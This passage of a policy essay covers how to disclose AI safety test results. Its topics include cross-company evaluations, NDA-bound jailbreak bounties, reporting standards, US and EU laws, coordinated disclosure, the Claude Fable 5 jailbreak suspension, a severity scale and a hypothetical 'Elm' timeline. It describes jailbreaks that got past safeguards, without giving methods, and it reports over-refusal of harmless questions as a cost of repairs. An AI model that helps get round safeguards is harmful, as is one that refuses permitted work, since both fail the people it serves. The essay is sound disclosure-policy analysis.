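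The results were mixed enough that neither company could simply advertise them. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models overall, or better. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more often than the Anthropic team had expected. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to catch made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time.

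Both companies warned against treating the scores as a ranking. In one of its tests, OpenAI reused attacks that people had developed against particular models, so the test may have missed different weaknesses in the other models. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for errors by its automated grader. OpenAI published this correction even though it helped a competitor.

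Anthropic hid the models' names from its grader, which was a Claude model, although the tested models' answers occasionally revealed their identities. An evaluator can use pseudonyms this way to reduce scoring bias and still publish the names afterwards.

The two companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. Bowman and colleagues don't suggest that this was a condition for naming the models. The arrangement probably worked partly because each company was testing the other, so one that misrepresented its rival could expect the same in return. An independent evaluator can't apply that pressure. But two companies in this position could also agree to go easy on each other, so cross-tests are a poor substitute for outside ones. Buyers also learned less from the names than they might have, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August and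 the OpenAI models tested were no longer the company's newest.

### Bug bounties and permanent confidentiality

Developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. These programmes can produce some of the most important evidence about a model's safeguards, but participants can publish almost none of it.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful biology questions in detail. Participants must sign an NDA. They may say that the programme exists and that they are taking part. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or other participants' identities. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share or publish everything they submit.

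OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of its biology questions. It put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA, as OpenAI (2025) had done in a similar bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was turning the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubling the top reward to $50,000. Participants still have to sign an NDA.

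Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a working jailbreak should stay secret until the developer has had time to fix it. They object mainly that these NDAs have no end date and cover far more than the jailbreak. Suppose a participant wants to say only that they found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and that OpenAI has fixed it. This would help an attacker very little, but OpenAI's terms cover it because it is a finding. The terms also don't clearly allow a participant to warn a government or another developer whose model has the same weakness.

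The companies also judge the submissions themselves. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks qualify by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI awards smaller prizes at its own discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a company has a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is, because admitting to a universal one would hurt its reputation. They don't show that either company has done so, and the NDAs make it hard for outsiders to check. The public learns how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long the repairs took only if the company chooses to publish those numbers.

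Both writers have a personal interest. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes the ranking described earlier. But the terms they criticise appear on the companies' own pages.

Anthropic is more open about ordinary weaknesses in its computer systems. It supports researchers' right to publish these and asks only to coordinate the timing. Its public security bounty excludes jailbreaks, and it does not extend the same right to publish to all of them. In 2026 Anthropic opened a separate channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use this channel without an NDA or payment, can publish after agreeing the timing, and can tell other affected developers.

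They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its hacking abilities within days of its launch. Anthropic may also consider biological weapons a greater danger. That would be a good reason to keep biological answers and working prompts secret permanently, but a much weaker reason to hide that the safeguards failed.

Researchers who find jailbreaks in other companies' models have fewer options. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, and argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across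 several disciplines instead of individual fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave may be right that fear of lawsuits also keeps companies quiet, because a report on file could later help someone prove that a company knew of a danger. They propose that NDAs should cover only full prompts and harmful answers, so that participants could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want developers to publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks, and they want an independent clearing house to handle reports. Narrower NDAs would be the easiest change to adopt, since Anthropic already accepts something similar for hacking.

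### What developers report about their own models

In a system card, a developer publishes the results of its own tests on its own model. The results identify the model, but the developer chooses the tests and how much to explain about them. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists the information outsiders need to judge a developer's tests for chemical and biological dangers.

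STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The first group covers what danger a test is meant to detect, which scores would confirm it or rule it out, and an example question. Developers should also give the number of questions and explain who or what graded the answers. They should state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on and what they did to get the best performance out of it (elicitation). They should report scores with a measure of uncertainty and compare them with those of human experts, or explain why they can't. The last group covers conclusions, including what evidence would have proved them wrong. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so a single test never has to meet more than 23.

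Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

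These are old models, and the companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so they are weak evidence about companies that published less. Deciding whether a report met a criterion took some judgement, and McCaslin had helped to write the standard. To limit this problem, two people assessed most tests separately, and the team then invited the companies to object.

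At least one report supplied some of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another. No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, described elicitation in full or stated what result would have shown that its conclusion about the model's capabilities was wrong. The last omission gives developers the most freedom, because they can see the score before deciding what score would have been worrying.

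The Virology Capabilities Test shows why a named score can mislead without this information. In the test, models have to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent. Readers would think o3 was no more capable in this area. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

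Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and might have equalled them on the other three. But the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favours the model. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so a reader can't tell whether a good score means the model can recall facts or plan a weapon.

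Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret, so STREAM accepts an omission if the developer explains that the information is sensitive and an outside party confirms what it contains. Reed and colleagues suggest that a single example question, with dangerous parts removed if necessary, would give readers much of what they need and do very little harm to a held-out test set. An evaluator that publishes anonymised results could follow STREAM's method by having an outside party confirm the models' names, versions and settings.

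### What the law requires

The laws on frontier models in California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to describe their own tests in their own words. None of these laws requires developers to publish their models' scores on a common safety benchmark.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, though they can lawfully report that none did.

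New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. A system card satisfies both laws if it contains the required information, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes for New York. The laws therefore make part of an existing practice compulsory but do not require the details listed in STREAM. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of the New York law dropped a requirement for outside audits.

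The public and the government receive different information:

| Law | Published by the developer | Sent to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Transparency reports; large developers add risk assessments in summary | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from large developers' internal use of models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from 2027 | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |
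| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full model report; technical documentation with test results, on request |

California lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York has similar exceptions. According to PolicyRisk, New York developers will have to explain their redactions and keep the complete records for five years. Investigators could later check whether a company had used an exception to hide an embarrassing result. A trade-secret exception is easy to apply too broadly in this field, because a company could claim that its test methods or its model's weaknesses are valuable to competitors.

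Some of the information the state receives is confidential from the start. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers also dropped a requirement that developers publish assessments of models used only inside a company. The state gets a confidential summary instead. The incident reports and summaries are both restricted results in the sense used earlier, so their value to the public depends on what officials do with them.

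SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If Elm often gave dangerous medical advice to individuals, its developer would not have to mention this in the risk summary. Even for biological weapons, the law doesn't specify which test to use, so two developers could both report low risk, one after a demanding test and the other after an easy one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to make a company publish something that would drive customers away.

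Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office could eventually use those rules to ask for more uniform reporting, though requiring a common benchmark would go far beyond asking for summaries.

The European Union requires more testing but doesn't make many more of the results public. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them and prepare technical documentation that includes the results. The public can't request this documentation from developers, though the EU's AI Office can. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. They publish a summary only if it is needed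 to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The Code is stronger on outside evaluators. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone suitable after a reasonable search. Companies must also give evaluators adequate time, information and access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators have to follow strict confidentiality rules, so being allowed to test a model before release doesn't entitle them to publish the results.

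The Code limits how long a company can delay publication of results from tests of models already on the market. A company that signs it agrees not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test these models in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

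## How can a failure be published without handing it to attackers?

The European code's limit on delay resembles coordinated disclosure, the usual way to report flaws in software. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, then publishes after a set period or once the maker has fixed it. Evaluators can handle a failed safety test the same way, but several conditions that make the practice work for software are weaker or missing for AI models.

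### Private notice, a deadline and a fix

The finder first sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker then has a fixed period, usually 30, 60 or 90 days, to confirm the flaw and release a patch. The finder may publish when the time runs out, or earlier if everyone agrees.

Attacks tend to increase after publication, as described earlier, so users are safer if the maker patches the flaw first. Goel and colleagues point out that a publication deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry and lets the finder get credit even if the maker is slow or never replies.

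If several companies' products share a flaw, a coordinator can contact all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it receives reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies and helps decide when to announce the flaw. This prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely, which AI developers can do under the confidentiality terms of their bug bounties.

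### What is different about AI models

People may disagree about whether a model has a flaw. A program that shows one customer another customer's bank statement is plainly broken, but a chatbot that explains how a poison works may be doing what its developer intended. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and proposes an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. Under that definition, outsiders can report little if the developer hasn't said what it intended. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes behaviour violating an unstated safety policy, which covers more problems but leaves more room for argument.

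**A fix may be partial.** Developers can often make a jailbreak succeed less frequently but not eliminate it, so some details may never be safe to publish.

**One weakness may affect several developers.** Lauren McIlvenny, who works at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find a problem in one system aren't checking whether other companies' systems share it. Suppose four developers need 5, 12, 20 and 70 days to repair the same weakness. If the finder publishes everything after 30 days, the slowest developer's customers are exposed for another 40. If the finder waits for all four repairs, the other three developers' customers aren't told about the weakness until at least 50 days after their own models were repaired.

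**There may be nowhere to send the report.** Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and others. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked for the model's name but not its version or the product through which the reporter had used it. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know these channels existed.

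The survey also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum do have a channel for this. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among members to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the channel.

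### Attacks that MLCommons keeps secret

Goel and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure for AI. Their policy is to describe the attacks only to the owners of the tested systems, which they say follows the norms of coordinated disclosure.

Unlike ordinary coordinated disclosure, this policy sets no date for revealing which attacks were used. It also serves a different purpose, because the attacks were already public and secrecy could do little to give developers time to prepare. Goel and colleagues say that even naming the source papers could compromise the benchmark, presumably because a developer that knew the list could train its model against those attacks and little else. But the owners of the tested systems now know the attacks and could do this anyway, which gives them an advantage over developers whose models were not tested.

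The policy is therefore a reasonable way to protect a test, but a poor example of how to disclose a new weakness. MLCommons plans to reconsider the balance before it publishes scores in version 1.0, and may adapt the reporting tiers that the Frontier Model Forum drew up for biology.

### Reporting tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers divide the information from a biological safety test as follows:

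| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, broad methods, models tested, a harmless or redacted example task, main findings and limitations; full results on public benchmarks |
| Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and analysis, ways of raising the model's performance |
| Those who have to act, such as the developer or a security agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

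Details of a vulnerability can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time. The forum suggests 12 months as an example, which is about four times the longest usual wait before disclosing a software vulnerability.

The forum's rule is to share a report that some model is exploitable only with trusted experts, even if the report omits the model's name and the method. This is stricter, at least for biology, than the practice of AISI and MLCommons, which both published anonymised failures openly.

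The forum's advice on naming models is inconsistent. It says that evaluators should name a model that is already public, because outside experts can then help to reduce the danger. It also says that they should not publish that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. Evaluators who find such a weakness in a public model can follow both pieces of advice only if they list the models they tested without saying which one failed. But a reader could then try to work out which model on that short list failed.

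The amount of detail can also reveal the result. Some experts told the forum that developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because others need to check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the forum lets researchers publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Each approach makes sense on its own, but readers who know both can infer bad news from a short report. To avoid this, an evaluator has to publish the same kinds of information whatever the result.

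The forum's members are developers, so they have an interest in keeping their models' weaknesses private. They call the tiers preliminary. The case for secrecy is stronger in biology than in other fields because the possible harm is so large and defences are slow to build.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a widely used model, and nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

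Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that on the night of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

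On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone, only about a day after Amazon's call.

The two sides disagree about what happened that day. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't provide details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the official letter contained no specifics either. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a different account from the White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. It is also unclear whether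 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, ran its tests on its own initiative or because the government asked.

Anthropic disputed the severity. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's reaction did not match the report's contents.

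An administration official told Axios that the government was worried about this model because no other had reached the same level of ability. Both positions could be correct, since the jailbreak may have been minor while the abilities it could expose were unusually dangerous. Outsiders can't settle the question because most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, including the report that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

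Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. By Anthropic's own figures, the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some users then complained that the model refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

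Neither Axios nor Nolan describes Amazon privately notifying Anthropic and giving it time to make a repair before going to the government. The repair took less than three weeks, so it would have fitted within the shortest usual disclosure window. But Anthropic was working under extraordinary pressure, with its best models offline, and might have taken longer to respond to a private report that it considered minor.

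Waiting is also dangerous if attackers already know the weakness. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak. Semafor didn't know what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with the company.

The public learned which model had failed without learning the method, so a developer and a government can separate the two even in a crisis. But the public had no independent judgement of how serious the failure was. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes a letter of 14 June in which security researchers asked for a more open procedure.

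### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It had worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, for findings that give an attacker nothing new, to CJS-4, for critical findings. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

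The assessor scores the jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for example if no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, it is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

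A published severity level needs a date because a jailbreak's severity can change over time. Anthropic illustrates this change with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak belongs at or near the bottom of this scale. That score may well be correct, but someone other than the developer should assign it.

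The scale is also an awkward guide to publication. A technique that is already public gets the full score for being easy to obtain, so publishing a secret jailbreak can raise its level. A developer could cite this as a reason never to publish one. To decide when publication is safe, an evaluator also needs to know how well the fix works, and should score the jailbreak again once the fix is in place.

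*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other developers' models, judge its severity and authorise publication. They would consider how many kinds of request each jailbreak works on, whether it still works in long conversations or autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could obtain it.

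Testing other developers' models would deal directly with shared weaknesses, which Anthropic's scale doesn't address. But officials would also control what the public learns, and in the Fable 5 case they were a party to the dispute. The NSA has a further conflict of interest, because it breaks into computer systems to gather intelligence and might want some weaknesses to stay secret.

Anthropic opened the reporting channel for Fable 5 described earlier. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to start work on the most severe ones as soon as it confirms them. These commitments are useful, but they come from one company and mainly concern hacking.

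### Proposals for a clearing house

A clearing house would receive each report once and pass it to every affected developer. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed such a centre. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation that would also grade each jailbreak by a common standard, set a limited period of secrecy and help the researcher publish afterwards. It would publish statistics on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. The repair times alone would be valuable, because they would show how long evaluators need to wait before publishing.

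FLARE-AI is an early version of the reporting part. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces a standard report that the recipients' software can read. The reporter chooses who receives it. If they send it to CERT/CC, its experts can review the report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from the system when it launched in July, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The team had tried prototypes with security researchers, but left it to future work to test whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

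Telling more developers also creates more chances of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a jailbreak before the fix, the chance that at least one of 12 recipients leaks it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. A coordinator can reduce this risk by sending the working prompt only to developers whose models it has confirmed are vulnerable. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place could attract attackers, and designed FLARE-AI so that it doesn't store them centrally, though the recipients still store the reports they receive.

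Longpre and colleagues also expect small developers to have more trouble than large ones connecting their systems to the service, and they expect disputes over what counts as a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that participating developers should fund the rewards, but this would make the clearing house partly dependent on the companies whose failures it grades.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if Google is right about the harder cases, the need for long-term work is mainly a reason to keep some methods secret for longer, and only a weak reason to have no channel for reporting them.

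### What to publish, when and to whom

For AI models, it makes more sense to set a separate publication date for each part of a result. Software security can use a single deadline because a patch usually makes the whole report safe to publish. The model's name and overall score help attackers relatively little, so an evaluator can publish them on a fixed date even if the developer has done nothing. The evaluator should withhold the method until the developer has fixed the failure, and should keep private any prompt that still works.

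The table below is the author's synthesis. No organisation has adopted it, and the delays are judgements.

| Type of result | What to publish | Delay | Who receives more | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | Name, version, overall score, scores by type of harm, a few sample prompts | 14 days, so that the developer can report errors | The developer: its model's unsafe answers | Buyers need the name, and there is no jailbreak to protect |
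| Safeguard strength, before a fix | The list of models tested, at once; name, version and overall score, at the deadline | 30 days | Every affected developer: methods and transcripts; a government institute: severe cases | The developer has time for a repair but can't suppress the score |
| Safeguard strength, after a fix | Name, scores before and after, scores by type of harm, class of method | None after the retest, except that a shared method waits for the other developers | The developer: the remaining failures | Readers can see the weakness and how well the repair worked |
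| Dangerous capability | Name, version, broad methods, whether the model crossed a set threshold | Until the evaluator has tested the safeguards, but at most 90 days | The developer and a government institute: full scores and answers | An exact ranking would show attackers which model is most worth misusing |
| Unreleased model | Nothing until release, then as in the rows above | Until release or cancellation | The developer and a government institute: full results, at once | The public can't use the model yet, and the developer can still change it |

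If a model gives dangerous help when someone simply asks for it, the question is itself a working attack, so the evaluator should follow the rules for safeguards. The 30 days help less with an open-weight model, because its developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so two weeks to check for errors may be enough. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, customers may need an immediate warning that still leaves out the method.

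The rule for unreleased models also covers cancelled ones, so that developers can't quietly discard bad results, as some could on Chatbot Arena. The evaluator's contract would have to allow this. The government institute should have the results from the start, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public can.

### Elm's score, from test to publication

Suppose Elm is available only through its developer's service. On 1 March, 480 of Elm's 1,200 answers in the evaluator's jailbreak test are unsafe, giving it a score of 60 per cent. People check a sample of the grader's labels before the evaluator contacts anyone.

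On 3 March the evaluator publishes the list of five tested models without their scores. It sends Elm's developer the score, the unsafe answers and the methods that produced them, and says it will publish on 2 April. One of the methods also worked on Dogwood, so Dogwood's developer receives a private report on the same day.

Elm's developer disputes 30 of the labels. The evaluator accepts five objections and checks the other four models' answers for the same mistake. Elm now has 475 unsafe answers, which still rounds to 60 per cent.

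On 20 March Elm's developer releases a repaired version. When the evaluator repeats the original prompts, Elm scores 95 per cent, higher than Alder's 92. But the developer has seen the prompts that Elm failed, so it may have blocked only those inputs. The evaluator therefore writes 1,200 new prompts that use the same methods, and Elm scores 76 on them. Cedar, which hasn't changed, scores 78 on both sets, so the new set doesn't seem to be easier.

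Elm has improved by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The evaluator also finds that Elm now refuses 9 per cent of harmless questions, up from 5 per cent, so the repair has made it less helpful to ordinary users.

On 2 April the evaluator publishes all five models' names and scores. Elm's entry gives 60 per cent for the old version and 76 per cent for the repaired one, with the dates of both tests and the rise in unnecessary refusals. It describes in general terms the methods that worked only on Elm and that the repair now blocks. The evaluator withholds the method that also worked on Dogwood until Dogwood's developer has repaired that model. It also withholds the prompts, because Elm still fails on almost a quarter of the fresh ones.

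If Elm's developer had ignored the report, the evaluator would have published the score of 60 on the same date and withheld all the methods. Either way, a customer who chose Elm in March would not have known its score.
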